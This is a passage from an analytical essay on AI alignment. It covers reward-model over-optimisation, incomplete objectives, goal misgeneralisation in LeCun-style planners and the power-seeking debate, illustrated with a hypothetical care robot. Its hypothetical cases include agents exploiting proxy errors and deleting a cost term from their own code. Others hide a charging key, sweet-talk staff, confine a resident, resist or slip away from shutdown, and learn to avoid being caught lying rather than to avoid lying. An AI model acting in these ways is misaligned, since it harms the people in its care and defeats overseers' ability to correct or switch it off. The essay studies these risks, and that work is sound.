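Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation directly. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and they trained smaller proxy models to predict its preferences. In one set of trials, a language model generated n answers to a prompt and the researchers kept the one that the proxy scored highest, which is a simple form of planning with one learned cost and no world model.

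They measured the strength of the selection by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For the best of n answers, the divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n. The large model's score for the chosen answers followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy and on its training data. The curve rises, peaks at d = α/2β and then declines, even as the proxy's score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula after trials with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted trials with up to 60,000. Independent normal errors would not produce a decline, so they concluded that the errors must have some other form. Larger proxies and more data improved the results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance.

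How far more data can help is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, true qualities are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and people choose which answers to compare without knowing which will matter later. Whatever method then selects the answers, the average real gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

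where K is the permitted divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. Even with p = 1 and no limit on K, raising M from a thousand to a million lifts the ceiling only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. The formula also indicates how hard to optimise: K should grow roughly with the logarithm of pM. Beyond that point, further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Their experiments, with a judge of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted the predicted dependence closely.

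### An objective that leaves something out

Errors need not be random, since a designer may have left out something that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which any such omission eventually does harm. In the paper's model, people care about L attributes of the world and are better off with more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The agent maximizes an objective that includes only some of these attributes.

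Their example is a system that recommends content. People value four things equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only the first two. If it starts with high levels of diversity and well-being, its progress might look like this.

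| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does good at first because revenue and engagement are still scarce. Anyone who tested it only up to the midpoint would conclude that the objective works.

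The loss in this example is modest because neglected attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if large enough changes in any direction make the world impossible or undesirable, and at least one neglected attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, the result applies to every incomplete objective that increases with the attributes it includes, and to every method of optimising it. The proof assumes that the agent optimises without limit, so an agent that stopped midway would have done only good.

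A learned cost can also leave things out. If people rate single video frames, their ratings will contain little information about Vera's privacy or whether she has had company this week, and a detector trained on them will barely respond to either.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The agent could leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain, but then it has to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. Alternatively, people could keep revising the objective to include whatever currently matters most, measured by the extra value per unit of resources. In the table, they would select revenue and engagement at the start and stop the system midway, where all four attributes matter equally. This works only if the agent wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and doesn't interfere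 with their ability to correct it. People also have to judge what matters most in each new situation, although they never need to write down a complete theory of what matters.

### Why low training error is no guarantee

Engineers normally check a learned cost by its average error on data like the training data. That average can become almost irrelevant when a planner uses the cost to choose actions. Suppose a cost is wrong by 10 in one situation out of 10,000 and exactly right in all the others. Its average error is 0.001. If the learned cost of the rare situation is low, the planner will steer towards it, and the error there will be 10.

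A standard inequality connects the two figures. Writing e for the error,

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{plans}}[e]\right| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]}\cdot\sqrt{C}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{plans}}}{p_{\text{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]$$

Here p<sub>train</sub> is how often a situation occurs in the training data and p<sub>plans</sub> is how often the agent's own choices lead to it. In the example, the first factor is 0.1 and C is 10,000, so the limit is 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the planner reaches it. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound with the same two ingredients for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training language models on people's preferences. It has to assume that the agent never reaches a situation with no chance of appearing in the training data,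 because otherwise there is no bound.

More labels reduce the first factor but may do nothing about the second. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) makes this point about a similar bound, in which the error on the labelled data stays limited but the coverage term can be arbitrarily large. It proposes labelling outputs that cover the range between the model trained on the learned reward and the model that training on the true reward would produce. Since nobody knows the true reward, the method has to allow for a class of rewards, any of which might be the true one.

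A better learning method can't remove the problem entirely either. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every learner, some true reward makes it fall short of the best achievable result by an amount of order √(Cε), where ε is the error that remains because the learner's models can't represent the reward exactly. This is a worst case, and a real planner might never find the places where its cost is wrong.

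### Errors of prediction and errors of cost

So far the error has been a single number, but in a planner it has two sources. Let ŝ be the state that the world model predicts for a plan and s the state that the plan really leads to. Let Ĉ be the learned cost and C* the cost that would perfectly express what the designers care about. Then

$$\hat C(\hat s) - C^*(s) = \left[\hat C(\hat s) - \hat C(s)\right] + \left[\hat C(s) - C^*(s)\right]$$

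The first bracket is the error of prediction and the second the error of cost.

Suppose the robot hands Vera tea straight from the kettle because its world model predicts that the tea will have cooled. Vera burns her tongue and winces. The predicted cost was 1, but the learned cost of what happened is 7, so the robot can compare the two and improve its world model. Now suppose that whenever Vera mentions her late husband, the robot changes the subject, and she smiles politely. The world model predicts the smile, and the learned cost is 1 for both the prediction and what happens. The true cost is 6, but the robot has nothing to learn from because everything went as predicted.

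Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, point out that an agent will correct over-optimistic predictions if it can act and observe the results. It seeks out the states it is over-optimistic about, so it soon experiences them. Experience doesn't correct errors in the cost unless a person supplies a new judgment. Better prediction can even make these errors more dangerous, because the planner can more reliably reach the states where the cost is wrong.

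In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish predicting incorrect futures from choosing unsafely among predicted futures. They warn that accurate prediction does not guarantee safety. For instance, some world models learn only what they need to predict reward, so a safe situation and an unsafe one can look identical to the planner if they have the same predicted reward.

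### What happens in real planners

The clearest recent evidence concerns prediction errors. Planners can search a world model in two ways. Some sample many action sequences and keep the best, as V-JEPA 2's planner did. Others use gradient-based planning, which starts from one sequence and repeatedly uses calculus to find the small change to the actions that would lower the predicted cost fastest. Gradient-based planning is much quicker than sampling.

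*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, including LeCun, 2025) compares the distance to the goal that a world model predicted for a plan with the distance that remained after running the plan in a simulator. On 50 unseen trajectories through a maze, gradient-based planning reduced the predicted distance but not the simulated one. With the sampling planner, the two distances were almost equal.

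They tried two ways of improving the world model. In one, they ran the gradient planner's action sequences in the simulator and trained the model on what happened. In the other, they altered states and actions slightly in the direction that most increased the model's error and trained it to predict correctly anyway. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Task | Gradient planner | After training on its own plans | After adversarial training | Sampling planner |
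|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object into place | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Getting past a wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |

The first method failed on two of the three tasks, which is surprising because it supplies data from exactly the places the planner visits, as the theory of coverage recommends. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the second method's success to a smoother relation between actions and predicted cost, with fewer false low points where the planner can settle. How much a planner exploits errors in its world model therefore depends on its search method and the shape of those errors, as well as on the amount of data.

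Engineers can also use exploitation to find and correct a model's errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) trains an agent whose reward is the world model's own error. The agent seeks out the situations where the model is most wrong, and engineers collect new data there. To do the same for a cost meant to track welfare, they would need people to supply the right answers in those situations.

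### Penalties for uncertainty

Another remedy is to make the planner avoid what it cannot predict well. Henaff and colleagues tested this in 2019 on driving. They trained a world model on 45 minutes of traffic-camera recordings from a stretch of Interstate 80, which contained 5,596 car trajectories. Then they trained a driving policy entirely inside the world model, to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} \left[\, C(\hat s_{t+i}) + \lambda\, U(\hat s_{t+i}) \right]$$

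C was a hand-written cost for getting too close to other cars or straying over lane markings. U measured how much predictions disagreed across several versions of the world model, each made by randomly switching off parts of it. The weight λ set how strongly U counted.

| Policy | Predicted cost | Uncertainty | Average distance | Reached the end safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.05 | 1,081.2 | 14.9 m | 0% |
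| With the penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 m | 73.5% |

The policy with the better predicted cost crashed or left the road every time. It did worse than a car that kept a constant speed and direction, which got through 16.2 per cent of trials. The penalty helped a lot, but the policy still did much worse than the human drivers, who had all avoided collisions. The test was probably harder than real traffic, because the other cars followed their recorded paths and did not react.

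The experiment tested errors of prediction only, since the engineers wrote the cost themselves. One could treat a learned cost in the same way by training several versions and counting their disagreement against a plan. A pessimistic planner does this when it replaces the predicted cost with a cautious estimate,

$$\hat C_{\text{cautious}} = \hat C + \kappa\,\hat\sigma$$

where σ̂ is the estimated uncertainty and κ the degree of caution. Pessimism has good theoretical support: the guarantee that *Pointwise or Pairwise* gives for it depends on coverage and error in much the same way as the worst case that no learner can avoid.

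But disagreement reveals only errors that the versions do not share. Several joy detectors might disagree about a film that the machine has edited to raise its score, because their training data contained nothing like it. They would probably agree about the drugged ward, because each was trained on the same kind of ratings and learned that smiling, grateful people are doing well. Pessimism would therefore protect Vera from the first mistake but not the second.

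### Agents that do not maximise

Other designs limit the search. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, such as the plans that a competent human carer might follow, and picks at random from the fraction q with the lowest learned cost. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If human carers would do something disastrous once in a million plans and q is 1 per cent, the quantiliser does it at most once in 10,000. This limit holds even if the learned cost is badly wrong, which no penalty based on the cost's own uncertainty can guarantee.

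Choosing from the top 1 per cent of plans instead of taking the best-looking one causes a moderate loss in performance. If quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, a plan from the top 1 per cent is on average 1.9 standard deviations better than an ordinary plan, while the best-looking plan of a million is on average 3.4 better. If the errors are heavy-tailed, this improvement disappears as the top fraction q shrinks, by the argument of Kwa and colleagues.

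A quantiliser needs a base distribution that is already fairly safe, and there may be none for tasks that no human has performed. Long tasks can also weaken the guarantee. If the agent selects from the top 1 per cent separately at each of three steps, the factor can grow to 100 × 100 × 100, which makes the guarantee useless in the example. Selecting among whole plans keeps the factor at 100 but becomes hard to compute as the plans get longer.

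Aspiration-based agents give up the idea of "as much as possible" altogether. Their goal is to bring the expected value of some quantity to a set figure. Suppose Vera's doctor wants her to drink six glasses of water a day on average. The world model predicts four if the robot reminds her at meals and eight if it reminds her every hour. The robot chooses the hourly reminders with probability

$$p = \frac{\text{target} - \text{low}}{\text{high} - \text{low}} = \frac{6-4}{8-4} = \frac12$$

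and adjusts its target for the following steps as events unfold. If the world model is correct and the target lies between the least and the most that any policy could achieve, the agent is certain to meet it in expectation. An instruction to achieve at least six would lack this restraint, because a maximiser would satisfy it too.

According to the formula from Gao and colleagues, a chosen plan's expected error is proportional to its apparent advantage over the average plan, so modest targets help by selecting for little error. Many policies usually meet a modest target, and designers can choose among them by general standards such as causing little change or behaving predictably. Such standards are needed because the robot could also average six glasses by alternating between none and twelve. But they take little account of people's welfare. A robot that reliably gets Vera to drink six glasses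 may do so by nagging her until she is miserable, and the target doesn't penalize this.

### What caution costs

Byrnes accepts that a penalty on unfamiliar situations could keep a planner away from the worst errors in a learned cost. He objects that it would also keep the planner from finding new ideas, which is the main reason for building such an agent. People would eventually be disappointed and turn the penalty down until the original problem returned.

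One of his examples shows how similar invention and exploitation can be. A student evolved programs to play five-in-a-row on an endless board, and one of them won by choosing moves so far away that its opponent crashed. A penalty on unfamiliar moves would have prevented this, but it would also have prevented brilliant moves that no one had played before.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) share much of Byrnes's worry. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes tends towards catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. But they also find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable results. The analysis by Aouad and colleagues suggests that this limit could loosen as people supply more judgments, though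 only slowly, because the permitted divergence grows with the logarithm of the data.

Designers could also penalize only unfamiliar effects on people, not unfamiliar methods. A robot could then use a new way to carry a glass of water without spilling it, because the outcome, Vera holding the glass, is familiar. The penalty would still rule out a new treatment for her illness, or at least delay it until people had judged its effects.

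While world models are poor, a company would want to keep the penalty, because in the driving experiment it turned a car that always failed into one that usually succeeded. The pressure Byrnes expects to turn the penalty down would come later, once prediction is good enough for the penalty to exclude more good plans than bad ones. By then, a penalty of the 2019 kind might have little effect, because it measures only the world model's uncertainty, which falls as the model learns. The drugged ward would become easy to predict and would incur no extra penalty, even if no one had ever told the agent what was wrong with it.

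## How the critic shapes what the agent wants

Even if the care robot's detector were perfect, so that its intrinsic cost rose exactly when someone suffered, the robot could still treat people badly. Pain that begins beyond the planning horizon affects the choice of plan only through the critic, which extrapolates from past costs. Byrnes's essay on LeCun's paper treats this as a separate problem from the detector's errors, because the critic can be wrong about a new situation even when the detector would be right.

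Here, an agent "wants" something if its planner favours plans that lead to it. What LeCun's agent wants in the long term therefore depends on its critic. In colloquium slides, LeCun (2022) also has the critic implement subgoals. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of notes on the architecture, describes changes in the critic as a model of the influence of culture, norms and other people. The critic would have to learn a norm as a pattern in past costs. For example, if broken promises have usually come before someone's distress, the critic will estimate a higher cost for a plan that breaks a promise.

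### Two explanations of the same costs

Take a very simple critic that multiplies each feature x<sub>i</sub> of the state by a weight w<sub>i</sub> and adds up the results. To reduce its squared error, each training step changes the weights by

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,\left[\,IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau)\,\right]x_i$$

where η sets the size of the step and δ, as before, is the delay between the state and the cost.

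Suppose the robot has several times lifted Vera from her chair too fast and strained her shoulder. Each time she complained at once, and that evening her shoulder ached and the intrinsic cost rose to 8. The state stored just after each lift records that Vera was hurt and that she complained, and either fact could explain the later cost. Let both features equal 1, let both weights start at 0, and let η be 0.25. The first estimate is 0, which is 8 too low, so each weight rises by 0.25 × 8 = 2. The next estimate is 4, and each weight rises by 1. The third is 6, and each rises by 0.5. Both weights approach 4, where the estimate matches the cost and learning stops. Weights of 8 and 0, in either order, would fit the same record equally well.

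The critic's final weights depend on how strongly the state represents each fact. A complaint is obvious, while a strained shoulder may show only in how Vera holds her arm. Suppose the complaint has strength 3 and the injury strength 1, and η is reduced to 0.05.

| After training step | Critic's estimate | Part due to injury | Part due to complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
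| 3 | 7 | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| In the limit | 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |

The complaint is three times as strong but gets nine times the credit, because its strength counts once when the weight grows and again when the critic applies the weight.

Now Otto moves in, unable to speak since his stroke. A fast lift would strain his shoulder too. A slow lift would avoid the strain but use extra power, at a cost of 2. Because Otto won't complain, the critic estimates a cost of only 0.8 for the fast lift, and the robot lifts him fast. That evening the intrinsic cost is 8. With weights of 4 and 4, the critic would have estimated 4, half the actual cost, and the robot would still have lifted him slowly.

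### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

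The critic in these agents had also learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor, the network that chooses the actions, ran through it in all 114 cases. Training on a single correct reward had given the actor and the critic different wrong goals.

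A planner that relied on this critic would presumably stop at the wall. It would do better if the coin lay within its planning horizon, because the reward for touching the coin would then count directly. But LeCun's agent also has a reactive policy, trained to copy the planner, and that policy could choose actions that don't match the critic's values, as the actor did here.

In another of their games, only opening chests earned a reward, and each chest needed a key. The agents trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them. Collecting keys had been a means to the reward, but the agents now pursued it as a goal.

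The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin as its example of the problem. Later work has studied which wrong goals agents learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, 96 of them on one object and then on another. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. When each object was given its own score, the scores predicted which object would be chosen more often in 90 per cent of the pairs held back from the fitting. Shape usually affected the choice more than colour did. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, however, agents trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. It is therefore hard to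 predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue.

Brown and Young explain their results with a small model of learning. If the agent starts with no preferences, training on an object with features φ gives another object, with features φ′, the value

$$V(\phi') = V(\phi)\cdot\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{\top}\phi}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}$$

where S describes how salient each feature is. With saliences of 1 for injury and 3 for complaint, an injury without a complaint gets one tenth of the full value, just as in the table above.

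They also found that goals learned early tend to persist and hinder later ones. The update rule shows how this could happen to the robot. If earlier experience had trained the critic to predict a cost of 8 after any complaint, its error after Vera's injuries would be zero, so the injuries would get no weight.

None of these agents had a world model or a planner. Langosco and colleagues and Brown and Young all used proximal policy optimisation, a method that trains a network to turn observations directly into actions. The evidence from planners concerns how well they predict and plan rather than whether they pursue the wrong goals. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests several kinds of world model on tasks that recombine familiar elements. A model trained on pushing a block, for example, performs poorly when the task is to avoid the block, even though this takes only ordinary movement. *VPFlow* (2026) describes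 a planner that reaches its goal despite large errors in its predicted states, so long as its value estimates are accurate. If this holds more widely, engineers should worry about the critic at least as much as about the world model. There appears to be no CoinRun-style test of a planner with a learned world model yet.

### Why the easier goal might win

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that if two goals favour exactly the same behaviour throughout training but sharply different behaviour elsewhere, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one. The result applies to any capable agent, with or without a planner, but does not establish how likely this outcome is.

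Byrnes thinks an agent that gets a reward whenever its supervisor smiles will likely come to want the smiles rather than want to be nice, even though being nice earns smiles. A smile is an easier concept to learn than niceness, it comes closer in time to the reward, and it predicts the reward better, because a kind act sometimes goes unnoticed.

The experiments support the point about ease, at least in small agents. LeCun's critic learns from the state a time δ before each cost, so timing matters. If δ is short, that state is more likely to include a complaint than the careless decision that led to it. The point about prediction depends on the intrinsic cost. A smile detector favours the smile, but a perfect detector of suffering would favour the intended goal, because injuries would predict its output better than complaints would.

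In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes extends the argument to rewards that depend only on outward behaviour. With such rewards, a penalty for lying produces the same record of penalties as a penalty for getting caught lying. No amount of experience would distinguish the two, because undiscovered lies never raise the cost.

### The case for the intended goal

Varied training is the best-tested reason to expect that the critic will learn what its designers meant. In CoinRun, putting the coin in random places in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agents then went for coins anywhere in the level. Adding a few silent injuries and a few harmless complaints to the robot's training would have the same effect, because only weights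 of 8 for injury and 0 for complaint fit all three kinds of case.

Training usually stops short of a perfect fit, so very rare cases may have little effect. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict in a fraction α of levels, pursuing the wrong goal lowers the average score by at most α. Training that stops within ε of the best average score therefore can't rule out an agent with the wrong goal when α is no larger than ε. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* and measure the threshold in three maze games. With ordinary training, agents kept the wrong goal until the goals conflicted in about 10 per cent of levels in two games and about 1 per cent in the third.

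They then tried choosing levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on levels where that goal conflicts with the intended one, so training concentrates on those levels. The best version, which could calculate the true best score, worked even when the goals conflicted in only one level in 100,000. A version that had to estimate the best score did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. All versions relied on a correct reward in the levels where the goals conflict. That is a reasonable assumption for cheese in a maze, but for human welfare it amounts to assuming that the problem with the intrinsic cost is already solved.

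Variety may also have a drawback. *Physics of RL* suggests, using a toy model, that more diverse training makes an agent more likely to reason about how to get reward, because that habit helps in every task. An agent with a flawed detector would then want whatever lowers the detector's output.

The robot also keeps learning after a mistake. When it hurts Otto, the intrinsic cost is 8 but the critic's estimate was 0.8, so the weight on injury rises by 0.05 × 7.2 = 0.36. After four such updates, the estimate is 2.1 and the robot switches to slow lifts. LeCun's critic learns from stored memories, so four replays of one lift might be enough. Overestimates of cost last longer. If Vera grumbles whenever the robot reminds her to take her tablets, the critic predicts a cost of 7.2 and the planner avoids reminding her, so the robot never learns that her grumbling is harmless.

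Correction also brings the critic closer to the intrinsic cost, including its faults. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes this danger of continued updating. Byrnes points out that he isn't trying to get heroin, although it would be intensely rewarding. Similarly, if the critic has never learned how well the drugged ward scores, the robot might not want to build it.

The third reason for optimism is that the world model may already contain the concept of welfare. Pain helps to predict what people do next, so a model trained on enough video of people may learn to represent it. One reader of Byrnes's work noted that vision models with no training on emotion can predict how pleasant people find an image. The critic would then only need to attach a weight to a concept already in the world model. If the injury feature in the example had strength 3 instead of 1, the estimate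 for Otto's fast lift would rise from 0.8 to 4, and at strength 6 it would be 6.4.

Byrnes has sketched a plan in which people label moments of human flourishing in videos so that part of the critic attaches to that concept. He called it a lousy method with more than zero chance of working. A good world model would also represent complaints, praise and perhaps the detector itself. Having the concept of welfare makes the intended goal easier to learn, but the critic could still attach to one of those instead. Nobody seems to have measured which of these concepts a large world model represents most strongly.

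On present evidence, Byrnes is right that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal, though optimists can reply that training on a modest number of cases that reveal the problem often fixes it. Both findings come from small agents in simple games. If the intrinsic cost is perfect, the optimists have the stronger argument about common, reversible harms, because the cost of each mistake corrects the critic. But if the cost comes from a detector like the one Byrnes described, the same process would teach the critic the detector's mistakes.

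### Cost terms that have never fired

Correction can begin only after the cost has risen. Byrnes argues that in most agents of this general kind, a cost term that has always been zero has no influence on what the agent wants now. Suppose the intrinsic cost is the sum of a battery term and a distress term, and nobody has yet been in distress. The recorded costs are then the same as they would be without the distress term, so the update rule gives the critic the same weights.

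If the agent understood its own code and could change it, it might delete the term. Suppose deletion would save a little computing power, worth 0.1. The critic's estimate is the same either way, so the agent would prefer deletion by 0.1. The agent might also delete the term because it foresaw that the term would one day change what it wants and interfere with its present plans. In either case, the term would be gone by the time someone was in distress.

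LeCun's design has some protection against this, because the critic also learns from the costs of imagined states. A robot that imagined dropping Vera would record a high cost without having to drop her. This protection covers only harms that the planner happens to imagine and the world model can represent. LeCun's ban on modifying the intrinsic cost would also prevent the deletion, if engineers could enforce the ban against an agent skilled at getting around obstacles.

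Engineers could also train the critic on simulated injuries, including silent ones, before the robot is used around residents. The critic would still have no training on harms that neither the engineers nor the planner had simulated. If one of those harms were fatal, even a perfect intrinsic cost would register it too late to help the victim.

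## Why an agent indifferent to people might harm them

If the detector misreads people, or the critic learns the wrong thing from it, the agent may have no working concern for anyone. A capable planner could then have reasons to deceive or obstruct people, even without any hostility toward them, because people control the robot's electricity, repairs and off switch, and its other drives depend on all of these.

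An agent indifferent to people might harm them while pursuing instrumental goals, which are goals that help it achieve its other goals. Byrnes's essay on LeCun's paper quotes a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a machine sent to get coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

### Energy, damage and curiosity

Byrnes applies the idea to three drives on LeCun's list, starting with energy. Suppose the care robot's battery term adds 10 whenever the battery runs flat, and the staff forget to charge it one day in twenty. Relying on them has an expected cost of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 a day. Taking the key to the charging cupboard adds 0.1 for effort and almost removes the risk, so the planner chooses to take it. The main remaining risk is that someone will take the key back, so plans that hide the key start to score well. In Byrnes's version, the machine sweet-talks people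 into recharging it or, better still, finds a way to recharge without asking.

A drive to avoid damage can also lead the robot to harm people, because they can damage it or fail to protect it. If Otto's wheelchair sometimes hits the robot in the corridor, keeping Otto out of the corridor lowers the expected cost. The cost function has no term for his wish to reach the garden, so confining him adds nothing to the cost.

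Curiosity lowers the agent's cost when it meets something new, and a robot in a nursing home soon runs out of new things to find. It could find more by leaving the building, or by upsetting Vera to see what she does. Staff who prevented this would be obstacles to lowering its cost.

The robot may resist being switched off if its cost can be negative. If no term ever falls below zero, and the world model predicts no further cost after shutdown, the robot can do no better than being off. However, LeCun allows the intrinsic cost to be negative for pleasure. A robot that expects curiosity to add −1 a day to its cost would lose that benefit by being off, which gives it a reason to resist.

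Designers could leave out all three drives, but Byrnes doubts that this would solve the problem. The agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and useful aims create similar incentives. For example, a machine whose goal is to design a better solar cell would benefit from more computing power, more money and fewer interruptions.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to show mathematically that such incentives are common. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible goals.

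Suppose the staff come to switch the robot off for good. It can let them, or it can slip away and settle in either the library or the garden. The three outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, in one of six possible orders.

| Off | Library | Garden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Let them |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Let them |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Slip away |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Slip away |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Slip away |
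| 0 | 5 | 10 | Slip away |

Slipping away is best in four of the six cases. The average reward is 5 for being off and 8.3 for the better of the two rooms. If the rewards are instead independent random numbers between 0 and 1, these averages are 1/2 and 2/3. With nine places to go instead of two, slipping away would be best in 90 per cent of the possible orderings of the rewards.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after another, and the two sets meet some further conditions on how they connect, then for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among states favour the first action as favour the second. They also show that agents concerned only with long-run average reward tend to avoid any single state they can never leave, and shutdown is usually modelled as such a state.

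These results cover optimal agents in finite worlds that they can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality. It requires only that the decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that rearranging its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads to shutdown has n rearrangements that lead elsewhere, and no two settings share a rearrangement, then at least n times as many settings lead elsewhere as lead to shutdown. In the table, n is 2.

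Changing an agent's reward can direct it only to goals it is able to reach. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so no choice of reward could direct it to a prize outside. Algorithms that explore better can be redirected by changing their reward, and Turner and Tadepalli expect that powerful planners can be too. Their result doesn't apply to an agent that takes the same action whatever its settings, and they don't consider it a cause for concern if the agent's goals match people's interests.

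Neither paper proves that agents will take resources from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that they will, but say they don't yet understand when power-seeking would disempower others. Their theory even suggests some restraint. For example, an agent crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it would leave the agent fewer options.

### What the philosophers dispute

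J. Dmitri Gallow objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because the money isn't worth the effort to him. Likewise, the robot's key is worth taking if the effort is 0.1 but not if it is 1.

Gallow asks in *Instrumental Divergence* what a perfectly rational agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random. He finds three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later. The third agrees with the table. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. The second bias is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*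 that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third supports a prediction of catastrophe, and he argues that the theorems don't establish it. He says that money would help him achieve his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

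He also objects to how outcomes are counted. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that going there is usually best. The same objection applies to the table. If the robot could be off in any of three cupboards, and each counted as a separate outcome, being off would be best in 60 per cent of the orders. But a sensible agent would treat the cupboards as equivalent, so the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what it will do.

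Even a correct count covers agents with rearranged rewards, so it doesn't establish how a particular agent will behave. A robot that values being off at 10 will let the staff switch it off, however many rearrangements of its rewards would make it avoid shutdown. Thorstad grants that someone might call such a robot lucky and argue that slightly different training would have given it other values. But that is a claim about training, which the theorems don't address.

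These criticisms greatly weaken the argument from randomly chosen goals, but they do less damage to the argument about LeCun's drives, because we know some of those goals. We can see why a robot with a battery term might take the key without counting reward functions. In the bank example, Thorstad's reasons for not robbing the bank are mostly concern for others, which an agent lacks if its cost omits people.

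Thorstad's other reason for optimism is that machines increasingly understand morality. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. A planner of LeCun's kind might predict people's horror at such a plan just as well, but the prediction would change its choice only if their horror raised the plan's cost.

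### Does it need a wish to dominate?

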